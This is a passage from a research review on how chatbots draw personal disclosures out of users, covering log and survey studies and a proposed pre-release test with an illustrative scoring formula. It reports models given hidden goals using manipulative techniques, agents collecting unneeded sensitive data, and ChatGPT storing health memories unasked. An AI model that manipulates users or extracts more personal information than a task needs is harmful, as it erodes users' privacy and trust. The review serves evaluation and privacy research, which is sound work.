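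Identifying information and sensitive information often appear separately. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for microdosing. The question revealed drug use, but the detector found nothing because it contained no name or address. WildChat may contain more such questions than ordinary use does, since free access through a third party could attract people with requests they would rather not make from their own accounts.

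*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) used a larger collection of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Users had created public links to these conversations, and search engines had indexed the links. In August 2025 the researchers collected 102,627 conversations, of which they could analyse 100,342. They deleted the chatbots' replies and used software to replace email addresses, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders. A language model then searched the remaining text for 44 kinds of private information and found at least one in 8.1 per cent of conversations.

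| Type of information | Found in the whole collection | Found by the model in a check of 200 conversations | Found by experts in the same check (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 3,485 | 24 | 11.7 |
| Personal profile (name, job, family) | 2,217 | 40 | 68.3 |
| Identity numbers and accounts | 1,030 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Contact details | 829 | 12 | 10.3 |
| Financial | 447 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Health | 327 | 21 | 21.7 |
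| Passwords and access keys | 250 | 1 | 2.7 |

The model found more disclosures of location than of any other type, but the three experts who checked its work found only half as many. The model often counted the mere name of a city as a disclosure. It also missed many mentions of job titles and employers, so profile details are probably the most common type.

It is harder to say whether 8.1 per cent is too high or too low. In the check, the model missed 31 of the 100 conversations in which the experts found private information, which suggests that the figure is too low. But it also flagged 14 of the 100 in which the experts found none. If it had made that mistake equally often throughout the collection, it would have flagged at least 14 per cent of all conversations, not 8.1 per cent. The 200 conversations in the check must therefore have been unrepresentative, and health does make up a far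 larger share of the findings there than in the collection, so the error rates from the check cannot be used to correct the overall figure.

The sample is also biased because it contains only conversations that people chose to share. Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore regard their rate as a lower bound. That is plausible for intimate matters, since few people would knowingly publish a conversation about their failing marriage. It is less obvious for names and employers, since people may share a conversation to show a colleague a CV or work document that contains them. The researchers' categories also leave out religion, political opinion and sexual orientation, so some of the most intimate disclosures would not have counted even if people had shared them.

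Their result on timing seems the most relevant to elicitation. About 2,000 conversations were long enough for the researchers to split into parts, and 20 per cent of these conversations contained private information, 2.5 times the overall rate. In the ones that did, 60 per cent of the private details came in the last quarter of the user's messages. Social penetration theory would predict something like this, with people disclosing more as they become more comfortable.

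There are more ordinary explanations, however. A longer conversation gives the user more chances to mention a private detail, whatever their mood. Mollaeefar and colleagues also point out that people may give background first and specifics later because the task requires it. Although risk is not the same as intimacy, the breakdown by risk is another reason to doubt that people were working up to their most sensitive disclosures. Of the details rated low-risk, 65 per cent came in the last quarter, compared with 54 per cent of those rated high-risk.

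### Donated histories and stored memories

Private chat histories are a better guide to what people say when they do not intend to share the conversation. The GDPR, the European data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and researchers can pay them to donate it. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and Europe this way. The histories contained about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. GPT-4o labelled 35 per cent of conversations and 22 per cent of exchanges as containing personal data.

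How often people disclosed personal data depended on how they used the chatbot. They did so in more than 35 per cent of exchanges in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18 to 20 per cent when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. Personal data was also common in practical conversations, appearing in more than half of those about job searches and drafting emails and about half of those about health. In the legal sense, personal data includes a name in a covering letter, which is not an intimate disclosure.

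The share of participants who disclosed something personal in a given month also rose, from 60–70 per cent early in the period to over 90 per cent later. This may partly reflect heavier use, because someone who has more conversations in a month is more likely to mention something personal at least once. The sample also favours heavy users, since every participant had held at least 100 conversations. People with the most embarrassing chat histories may have declined to donate them.

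In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found personal health information in 21.3 per cent of 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, about 10 per cent of conversations concerned health and half of those contained personal data, or roughly 5 per cent of the total.

Zaman and Hoque suggest that people in the four countries use ChatGPT as an informal doctor because doctors are scarce or expensive. That could explain some of the difference, as could their broader definition, which included diet, exercise and sleep habits. They rated only 3.6 per cent of conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, such as those that combined a stigmatised condition with details that could identify someone.

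ChatGPT can also store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these stored memories from the histories of 80 donors. In 96 per cent of cases, the message that led to the entry did not ask ChatGPT to remember anything. Some 28 per cent of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52 per cent recorded something psychological, such as a belief, a desire or a fear of failure. The memories of 35 per cent of participants included health information, although OpenAI's documentation said the system was trained not to store sensitive information unless asked.

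The 96 per cent figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and would have missed requests phrased in other ways. But Zaman and Hoque found a rate above 95 per cent in their own sample, using a search that covered four languages and allowed for misspellings. So it seems safe to conclude that ChatGPT made most of these entries without being asked.

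That finding concerns what the system stores, not what it elicits. A user who opens a conversation by mentioning an illness has volunteered that fact, even if ChatGPT saves it without being asked. Automatic storage can still make a disclosure more harmful. Zaman and Hoque found that memory tended to turn passing mentions of symptoms into lasting statements about a diagnosis.

### Disclosure to companions and well-being

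Researchers can also compare what people tell chatbots with how their lives are going. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, containing 464,687 messages in total. Only 11.8 per cent of those surveyed said companionship was their main reason for using the platform, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

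People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those who said they disclosed more. The published coefficients imply a gap of 0.28 points on the well-being scale at average disclosure and 0.66 points at one standard deviation above average. The difference between these two gaps was statistically significant (p = .002).

This result is less solid than it looks from the p-value, because it depends on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason. When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from how users described their chatbots, disclosure made a much smaller difference that was not significant (p = .185). A third version, based on the donated chats, did not produce an estimate. All three versions measured disclosure with a questionnaire rather than from what people actually told a chatbot.

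The direction of cause is also unclear because the researchers surveyed each person only once. Confiding in a companion may make people unhappier, perhaps by replacing conversations with friends. Or unhappy people may turn to a companion and have more painful things to tell it, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Something else, such as isolation, could also cause both the disclosure and the unhappiness. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want a companion and disclosed more to it, and isolation can lower well-being on its own.

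People's disclosures give some support to the idea that their unhappiness often came first. Among conversations with a high level of disclosure, 61 per cent dealt with emotional distress and 18 per cent with suicidal thoughts. Some users described mental health problems that went back to childhood trauma. A chatbot cannot have caused these problems, although it might have made them worse. Surveying people before they start using a companion and again some months later would help separate these explanations. Randomly assigning people to companions that encourage or discourage disclosure would help more, but it would raise ethical problems.

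Role-play makes the donated chats hard to interpret. Romantic role-play appeared in 68 per cent of sessions. One user described foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". That could be a painful memory or part of a story, and someone reading only the text cannot always tell which.

### What people say about their own disclosure

Interviewers can ask people why they disclosed something, which a log cannot show. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users, starting with what they meant by empathy. Most thought a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them. They still said its detailed understanding of their situation and its useful advice led them to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have.

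This is direct testimony about elicitation, because it compares what people said with what they would have kept to themselves. A chatbot seemed understanding partly because it remembered earlier details and asked insightful follow-up questions. Experiments have tested follow-up questions less than any other technique. The interviews are consistent with the suggestion that people confide readily in a partner that is openly artificial but has a human manner.

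Cao and colleagues' study doesn't show how common it is for people to disclose more to a chatbot that seems empathetic. It recruited only people who had already experienced a chatbot as empathetic, and all 21 had used one for therapy or companionship. Participants may also misjudge what they would have told a less sympathetic chatbot. If they disclosed more because the advice was useful, the advice may have required some of the extra information, which would then be elicited but not excess.

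Surveys reach more people but usually measure intentions. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) report a British survey of 211 people who used chatbots at least monthly. Respondents were generally reluctant to share sensitive information, but many struggled to work out how much they could leave out of a prompt before the answer became less useful. Only 7 per cent had opted out of having their conversations used to train models, and many wrongly believed that a model could later unlearn what they had told it.

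The survey's respondents reported what they would share if it was relevant to their task, so their answers are weak evidence about excess disclosure. Someone could be sincerely unwilling to give a chatbot their medical history without a reason and still mention a diagnosis when it asks a kind question.

In *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American users they had recruited partly through social media and their own contacts. Respondents were most hesitant to share credit card, social security and phone numbers, and more willing to share preferences and information about relationships. In a survey of 422 people cited by Mollaeefar and colleagues, chatbot users similarly often shared information about their health and opinions but rarely shared identifiers or passwords.

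If this pattern is general, people are more careful to protect details that would let a stranger find or rob them than details they would be embarrassed for a friend to hear. Software that detects names and account numbers would then underestimate how much people confide, because it mainly counts the information they guard most closely.

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, published in August. It found that 32 per cent of AI users, and 56 per cent of self-described enthusiasts, had told a chatbot something they had kept from people they trusted. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and offers its own chatbot service, which the same page promotes. Its interest in the result does not make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the survey's wording.

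The meaning of DuckDuckGo's figures depends heavily on the wording. In one place, the 32 per cent includes anyone who had confided in a chatbot about something they kept from a friend, a parent, a colleague or a health professional. Someone who discussed their salary with a chatbot but not with a colleague might count. DuckDuckGo makes a much stronger claim on the same page, that 43 per cent of parents who use AI had told it something they had "never shared with another person". Further down, it describes the same 43 per cent as having told AI something they never told a doctor, therapist, close friend, parent or child, a list that leaves out spouses.

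The survey is still some evidence that users tell chatbots things they do not tell certain people in their lives. This is compatible with the reluctance that Malki and colleagues found, because the survey counted anyone who had confided even once, including people who are generally cautious. But the survey cannot be used to determine whether the chatbot encouraged the disclosure or the user had been waiting for somewhere to make it.

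### How much of this was elicited

None of these studies gives the share of disclosures that a chatbot elicited. Mollaeefar and colleagues and Zaman and Hoque removed the chatbots' replies before looking for personal information. This was sensible, since a reply may contain an invented email address that software would mistake for a real one. But without the replies, "I was diagnosed in March" looks the same whether it opened the conversation or answered a question. Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify what users were trying to do and showed it both sides of the conversation, but did not label whether the chatbot had asked for the information. Gumusel and colleagues asked users whether chatbots avoid requesting unnecessary personal information, but these general opinions cannot be matched to particular disclosures.

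Karnam and colleagues labelled each exchange by whether ChatGPT had ended its previous message with a prompt (a follow-up question, a suggestion or a request for information) and whether the user went along with it. Users followed a prompt in 18 per cent of exchanges and declined or ignored one in 25 per cent. The remaining 57 per cent had no prompt. About 60 per cent of conversations in which users followed at least one prompt contained personal data, compared with about 40 per cent of those in which ChatGPT made prompts but users followed none.

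The comparison is partly circular, so it is weaker evidence of elicitation than it looks. If ChatGPT asks where someone lives and they answer, the answer counts both as following a prompt and as personal data. The comparison also covers whole conversations, so the personal data may have come before the prompt, and a long conversation has more chances to contain both. Many prompts were probably offers, such as offering to draft a letter, which is very different from asking about someone's marriage.

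A better measure would be how often personal data came in direct reply to a prompt. Karnam and colleagues could calculate this because they labelled personal data and prompts in each exchange, but they do not report it. The figure would contain some error, since GPT-4o's labels matched human judgment in 75 per cent of cases for prompts and 79 per cent for personal data.

A more suitable coding scheme exists, but researchers have used it only in the laboratory. Pineda and colleagues studied people sorting pipe fittings beside a robot. They recorded whether each disclosure was spontaneous or elicited by the robot, rated how personal it was, and separately marked which remarks were questions. A similar scheme for chat logs could separate answers to personal questions from replies to sympathy or offers of help. Coders would need to look back further than one message, because a chatbot may steer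 the conversation towards a subject over several turns before the user mentions anything private.

Such a dataset would also need a measure of depth. Kwok and colleagues sort disclosures into four levels, from public facts through preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability, with a separate category for small talk. Their scale would be a useful start, but a disclosure reaches the top level only if it is deep in at least two of three respects: information, thought and emotion. A bare statement of a multiple sclerosis diagnosis is deep in only one, so it would rank below an anxious remark about sending an email. Jiang and colleagues criticised an older scale for the same weakness.

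To identify excess disclosure, researchers would also have to know what the user wanted. The text often makes this clear, as when someone asks for help with a CV, but a person who starts with a question about work may want to talk about being lonely. It would help if donors marked what they had not meant to say in some of their conversations, although they would not remember perfectly. The records should also include the model version, the system prompt and any stored memories, since each could affect what the chatbot asked.

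Even perfect labels would show only which disclosures followed a prompt, not which ones the prompt caused. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 intimate disclosures in a set of logs answer a chatbot's question. If disclosures fell to 80 when the chatbot stopped asking questions, the questions had caused only 20 of them, and users would have made the other 40 of those 60 anyway. The labels could also miss disclosures that a warm tone encouraged without any question. Estimating the share of disclosures that the chatbot caused requires comparing similar conversations in which it behaves differently.

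A model update doesn't provide that comparison if other things change at the same time. After the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which Karnam and colleagues' participants followed at least one prompt rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent. The share of participants who disclosed personal data each month also rose. But the new model introduced voice conversation too, and people were asking about health more often, so it is impossible to tell how much the extra prompts contributed. Kwok and colleagues point out that the subject, length and depth of natural conversations tend to change together. A company could avoid this problem by switching off personal follow-up questions in a random sample of conversations and comparing what users disclosed with and without them.

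The experiments suggest that chatbots draw out at least some of what users disclose, since hidden instructions to collect data greatly increased disclosure and chatbot memory alone may have increased it by about a tenth. The logs show that people also tell ordinary chatbots a great deal, even when they only want a letter written. The two sources cannot simply be combined to estimate how much disclosure is drawn out, because the experiments do not show how often ordinary chatbots behave like the ones tested, and the logs do not show what users would have told a different chatbot.

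Privacy makes the missing dataset hard to build, because it would have to keep both sides of people's most intimate conversations. Mollaeefar and colleagues plan to delete their collection, and Karnam and colleagues must delete theirs within three years of finishing the project. Chatbot companies already hold such records on a far larger scale. They could code the conversations themselves and publish only the totals, but outsiders would need some way to check those totals.

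## How the capability could be measured before release

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer could measure how much personal information it draws out of people by randomly assigning participants to different systems and comparing what they disclose. There seems to be no standard test of this kind, but researchers have built most of the parts for other purposes, such as checking whether AI agents collect too much data or whether chatbots can change people's minds.

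### What to count

The test would start with a set of ordinary tasks, such as getting career advice, asking about a symptom, planning a budget or chatting. For each task, the developer would list the types of personal information that might come up. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a framework for comparing simulated users with real ones, offers a useful starting list of demographic details, physical characteristics and illnesses, relationships, past events, future plans and beliefs. The developer should add passwords and account numbers, which can be used for fraud, and things a person has kept from others, which software that looks for names and addresses will miss.

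Each type then needs a sensitivity weight, because otherwise a hobby counts as much as a psychiatric diagnosis. *ToolMinimize* (2026) audits the personal data that AI agents pass to outside tools. Calls in the "personal" domain contained the most personal items (7.71 per call, against an average of 5.88), but healthcare calls had the highest score after weighting for sensitivity (18.18, against an average of 13.98).

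The weight given to each type of information is partly a value judgement. A developer could base the weights on a survey of how willing people are to share each type, but averages hide large differences between people. For example, giving an address is harmless for most people but dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner. It would be sensible to publish results under several sets of weights and to distrust any ranking of systems that changes with the weights.

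Counting overlapping items in full would also exaggerate how much someone has disclosed. For example, a person who mentions a wife reveals both their marital status and something about the size of their household. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) give less weight to attributes that are closely related to others, such as household and personal income.

The developer must also decide which items each task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents that look up records, counts an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. The researchers identified the necessary items for each of 1,182 cases before testing any model, and allowed for tasks with more than one acceptable solution. By this rule, the chatbot in the promotion example would probably need to know about the user's exhaustion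 but not the diagnosis, since it can advise against constant travel without knowing why the user finds it so tiring.

The rule is harder to apply to advice, which rarely has one correct answer. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes an automated alternative that searches for the smallest disclosure in a prompt that still leaves the answer useful. The amount of redundant information varied between models, so what a user needs to disclose depends partly on which model is answering. Comparisons between systems would be fairer if they defined need by what a competent adviser would require. Otherwise, intrusive questions could count as necessary only because a weak model can't give useful advice without the answers.

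### Which systems to compare

The developer should run the model at least twice, once as released, to measure its propensity, and once with instructions to draw out personal information, to measure its capability. Google DeepMind's work on manipulation suggests splitting the second run in two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some people talked to a version with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version that had the goal but was given no techniques and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

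In the conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained manipulative techniques when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions often did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. If elicitation works similarly, evaluators would need to measure what people disclose as well as how often a chatbot asks intrusive questions.

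To measure a model's propensity to manipulate in ordinary use, the developer would have to give it only the system prompt it will have after release. Akbulut and colleagues treat the version with only a hidden goal as evidence of the model's own propensity, but a model with a hidden goal is not in ordinary use.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model as released | Propensity |
| Model told to collect personal information, with no techniques suggested | Capability when the model has to find its own approach |
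| Model told to collect personal information and given techniques | Capability with expert help |
| Plain baseline model | Disclosure to a chatbot that asks only what the task requires |
| Web form | Disclosure without conversation |
| Skilled human interviewer | Whether the model does better than a capable person |

If a model refuses an instruction to collect personal information, the refusal is evidence about its safeguards but not about its capability. Users may find ways around the safeguards, so the developer should also test a version that does not refuse.

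The plain baseline should stay the same across releases so that developers can compare results over time. It should also ask the questions that a task requires. The benign chatbot that Zhan and colleagues used rarely asked for personal data, so almost any other chatbot would have looked intrusive by comparison. A comparison condition can also be too strong. The cards in DeepMind's health studies were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model seemed least effective there.

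For a fair comparison with the web form, skipping a question in the chat should be as easy as skipping one on the form, perhaps by pressing a button. Adding a group that uses the chat without the button would show how much of a chatbot's advantage comes from the awkwardness of refusing to answer.

Comparing the AI with a human interviewer is the most expensive comparison to do well. A study of persuasion by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, shows the effort required. They held a tournament in which 1,154 people tried to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research each and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

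Therapists, journalists, survey interviewers and police interviewers are the obvious recruits for elicitation. They would need practice in text chat, the same instructions as the model, and some reward for success. Rewarding them is more troubling here than in a debate, because an interviewer who could earn a bonus may press someone who is upset. Researchers could reduce this risk by making the bonus depend on the interviewer staying within agreed limits.

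It is unclear whether AI would beat skilled interviewers as it beat the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The restriction also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which suggests its advantage came mostly from the amount of information it provided, but interviewers often get people to talk by saying little. A speed-limited version of the model would be worth including in an elicitation test because it would help separate conversational skill from the ability to write a lot quickly.

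The DeepMind results also varied by subject and country, and people in India usually responded differently from people in the other two countries. A developer therefore can't assume that results from career advice in English will hold for health advice in Hindi.

### A formula, with invented numbers

The following score for excess disclosure is an illustration, not an established measure:

Excess disclosure = (1/N) Σᵤ Σᵢ (wᵢ × dᵤᵢ × nᵤᵢ) − B

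Here N is the number of users and wᵢ is the sensitivity weight of item i. The value of dᵤᵢ is 1 if user u disclosed the item and 0 otherwise, and nᵤᵢ is 1 if the user's task did not need the item and 0 if it did. B is the same average for the plain baseline model.

Suppose the user in the promotion example discloses a job title (weight 1), exhaustion (2), a diagnosis (5) and that nobody at work knows about it (3). The task needed only the first two, so the conversation scores 5 + 3 = 8 for the other two. If the average score over all users is 2.4 for the model and 0.9 for the baseline, excess disclosure is 1.5. Subtracting the baseline removes most of what people would have volunteered to any chatbot.

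Kaneko and colleagues use a similar weighted sum, but count the attributes a language model can correctly infer from the stored record. That would be a useful second score, because a user can reveal something without stating it. When their simulated users declined to discuss a subject, the model's next guess shifted towards the more sensitive answer, such as having no health insurance. Counting only explicit disclosures would score such a refusal as zero.

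The formula also counts lies as disclosures, which can reverse a comparison:

| | Items per conversation | Share true | True items per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| System B | 3 | 95% | 2.85 |

System A leads on the raw count, and System B leads on true items. Weighting the true items could reverse the order again. If A's all concerned health, with a weight of 5, and B's all concerned hobbies, with a weight of 1, A would lead by 10 to 2.85. A developer should report all three figures, because readers could not tell from one figure whether a system had drawn out more items, more true items or more heavily weighted ones.

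Secret information is difficult to verify. Zhan and colleagues could check answers only against facts that the recruitment website held. Researchers could instead show participants a list of their disclosures after the conversation and ask them to mark each as true or false, without correcting the false ones. Some would lie again, but they would have less reason to, and researchers could test their honesty on the few facts the website holds.

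The score also depends on what private information people have, since a healthy person has no illness to reveal. Random assignment balances this on average, but a few extra people with serious secrets could distort the result for a small group. Researchers could ask participants some days earlier which subjects apply to them, mixing these questions with many others to avoid putting participants on their guard. In *Privacy and self-disclosure online*, Paine, Joinson and colleagues measured both people's general disposition to disclose and their behaviour. Adjusting for that disposition would make comparisons between systems more precise.

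### Depth, awareness and regret

A weight for a type of information doesn't measure depth, which depends on what the person said about it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) gives each message three separate scores from 1 to 3, for information, thoughts and feelings. A bare statement of a diagnosis would probably score 3 for information and 1 for feelings, whereas the scale that Kwok and colleagues use would probably place it one level below the top.

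Language models can do much of this scoring. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a model sorted users' messages into three levels of disclosure and agreed with human annotators 92 per cent of the time on average. People should still check a sample. Where possible, they should see only the user's messages, because they might recognise the system they are rating from the chatbot's style.

Measuring awareness requires asking participants directly, which Zhang and colleagues did not report doing in the Tsinghua trial. In a better test, researchers would first ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do, and then whether they thought it was trying to get personal information. They would ask the baseline group the same questions, because some people suspect any chatbot. If 30 per cent of the instructed model's users and 20 per cent of the baseline group were suspicious, only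 the 10-point difference would be evidence of detection.

Participants could also list what they remembered revealing, and researchers could compare each list with the transcript. In the five-day study of relationship advice by Akbulut and colleagues, this would have helped to explain why people's own reports did not match the software's count.

Regret may be the closest of these measures to actual harm. Researchers could ask people at the end of the session, and again some weeks later, whether they wished they had kept anything to themselves. The first question should come before the researchers explain the study, because anyone who learns that a chatbot had instructions to extract secrets is likely to regret talking to it. Before the later question, everyone, including the baseline group, would need to have received the same explanation.

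Reporting regret as a share of everyone assigned to each system shows how many people that system left worse off in this respect. Reporting it only among people who disclosed something would be misleading, because different systems may draw disclosures from different kinds of people. The rate might be high for a system that persuaded reluctant people to confide, but would be low for one that drew out the same disclosures only from people happy to talk.

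### Real people and simulated users

Paying human participants would cost little compared with developing a leading model. Li and colleagues paid $4 to each person in their study of interview chatbots, which took a median of 19 minutes. A developer would need about 390 people per system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two systems. At the same rate, six conditions would cost about $9,400, excluding recruitment fees and interviewers' pay. The cost would grow quickly with more languages, more subjects and repeated sessions.

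Ethics is the greater obstacle, because a model does well on the test when participants tell it things they would rather have kept private. A more capable model may therefore cause more harm during the test. The researchers would have to warn participants that private matters might come up, let them stop without losing payment, and delete what they said. Akbulut and colleagues ended their manipulation studies with a video and a written explanation, and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood them.

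One compromise would be to give real people invented secrets and pay them a bonus for keeping them. Researchers would know exactly what each person was hiding, and nobody would lose any privacy. But losing a small bonus is very different from feeling shame, and telling an invented secret brings no relief. The test would therefore measure how well a system outwits people more than how readily they confide in it.

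Simulated users avoid the ethical problem and let evaluators run thousands of conversations overnight, but it is hard to make them withhold a secret as a person would. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) reports that when the model playing the client had the whole profile from the start, it was hard to control what it revealed.

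*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem in customer service. Simulated customers volunteered the relevant information at once and stayed polite. AI agents succeeded in up to 77.8 per cent of tasks with them, compared with 63.6 per cent with real people. In a test of elicitation, such openness would raise every system's raw score. It could also hide the differences between systems, because a skilled questioner would have nothing left to draw out.

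Several designers have responded by withholding secrets from the model until the conversation meets certain conditions. In the motivational interviewing study, a separate controller releases one more fact, releases nothing or makes the client refuse after each message. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) gives each hidden fact its own condition for release and a required level of trust. Trust rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when the clinician is dismissive.

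These rules prevent accidental leaks, but they also partly determine the result in advance. If considerate replies always increase trust by rule, a considerate chatbot will get the secret. The test then measures whether a system behaves as the designers think a good listener should, which may not be what makes real people confide. *PatientAct* (2026) is better grounded in evidence, because its trust levels come from a study of 212 real counselling sessions. But people go to counselling to talk about their problems, unlike someone who wants help with a CV.

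Simulated people may also be too compliant in general. Counsellors who practised with the simulated patients in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) found them realistic but wanted more resistance and ambivalence. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap in behaviour.

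*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on privacy. It tested how well nine language models could predict the answers that 1,000 people from five earlier studies gave to questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4 per cent of the time when given the person's attitudes and experience with AI, and about 36 per cent when given no information about them. Larger models and more reasoning barely improved accuracy. Predictions were least accurate for people with a lot of experience of AI, who are likely to make up much of a new chatbot's audience.

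Simulated users could still be useful, because a simulator that is wrong about individuals could be right about averages. The five studies also used survey questions, which differ from decisions made during a conversation. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes a more relevant check of whether simulated people reproduce the results of published experiments. In one test, they should submit real information more often when they can see a link to a privacy policy, as real people did. A developer could run similar checks on the effects of question order or hidden instructions to collect data. If simulated users failed to reproduce those effects, the developer would have little reason to trust them on anything new.

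A simulated user can also distort the chatbot's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues generated conversations between their model and simulated people, the model used manipulative techniques more often than with real participants. Simulation could give a false measure of propensity even if the developer assessed only the chatbot's messages.

A developer that uses simulated users should audit them. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal advice, tests its simulated clients in 72 cases. One check removes a fact from what the client knows, then asks about it to see whether the client admits ignorance or makes something up. Another mentions only a legal topic, and clients rarely revealed hidden facts in response. Checks like these make simulated users good enough for finding obvious problems early and noticing changes between versions. Flemings and Annavaram suggest simulating early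 and then, closer to release, confirming the results with people, which seems right for elicitation as well.

### What existing benchmarks cover

The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 cover behaviour close to elicitation but do not measure elicitation directly. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for manipulative design patterns in chatbots' replies, such as altering the meaning of a user's text when rephrasing it. *INTIMA* (2025) distinguishes replies that reinforce companionship, such as those presenting the chatbot as better than human company, from replies that maintain boundaries by directing people to real-world support. Both score what the chatbot writes, so they could help measure propensity, but they do not test whether a user would disclose more in response.

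Other benchmarks reward models for asking questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a simulated user makes a vague request and reveals each hidden detail only when a question closely matches it. For example, asking where the user wants to eat reveals only the neighbourhood. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) rewards agents for asking about preferences that will be useful in future tasks. It warns that a system optimised for this without suitable limits could ask intrusive questions and collect too much personal information.

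Such benchmarks could measure excess disclosure with a small change. Designers could give the simulated user private details that the task does not need, and subtract points whenever the model obtained one. A model recommending a restaurant would then gain points by asking about the neighbourhood, and lose points if it got the user to reveal who they were meeting and why the two had argued.

*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) comes closer to testing capability. In its simulations, one language model has a malicious goal, such as posing as a journalist to obtain financial details, and another plays a victim with particular personality traits. Removing the malicious goal produces harmless conversations for comparison. This would be a convenient way to screen a model, but the victim is a language model instructed to have those traits, so its susceptibility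 is not evidence about real people who have them.

*PrivacyPeek* provides the clearest scores, although its agents look up records instead of questioning people. All ten agents obtained sensitive data that their task did not need, at rates ranging from 6.8 per cent of cases for a small Llama model to 52.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The models are now old, so the scores matter less than the method.

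An agent that refuses every task would get a perfect privacy score, so *PrivacyPeek* also calculates each rate among completed tasks only. This raised the rates by between 0.5 and 3.1 percentage points. Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more unnecessary data (a rank correlation of 0.82). But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly the same share of tasks, 85.7 and 86.5 per cent, and GPT-5.1 over-collected in only 20.6 per cent of cases, so being useful evidently did not require collecting too much. A test of elicitation should likewise report both how well each chatbot helped people and how much it drew out of them.

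### Disagreement about what was needed

The formula's accuracy depends on its judgements about need, which vary with context. In the promotion example, a careful adviser might well want to know about the diagnosis because of the employer's duties. People's general attitudes do not settle such cases. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82 per cent of its respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. This supports protecting the records, but it does not show whether a particular question was out of place.

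A developer could handle disagreement about whether an item was needed by adding a third label for arguable items and calculating the score twice, once counting those items as needed and once as not needed. If the diagnosis in the promotion conversation is arguable, the conversation scores 3 when the diagnosis counts as needed and 8 when it does not. If one system does better than another on both scores, the disagreement does not affect their ranking. If the ranking changes, the developer should report that instead of choosing the more convenient score.

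A deeper objection is that people's purposes change. Someone who came for career advice may find that they wanted to tell somebody about an illness. Evaluators could account for this by asking participants afterwards which disclosures they were glad to have made, but a skilled manipulator could make people feel glad. It would be better to report both whether the task needed each disclosure and whether the user later regretted it. A disclosure that was unnecessary and later regretted is much stronger evidence of a problem than one that was only unnecessary.

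Companion chatbots are even harder to assess, because an open-ended friendship has no specific task by which to judge whether a disclosure is needed. The developer could ask participants before the first conversation which subjects they would prefer to keep to themselves, then count how often the chatbot got them to discuss those subjects anyway. People may change their minds for good reasons, so the count would not show that every such disclosure was harmful, but it would at least compare the chatbot's influence with a limit the user had set beforehand.

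### One session and months of use

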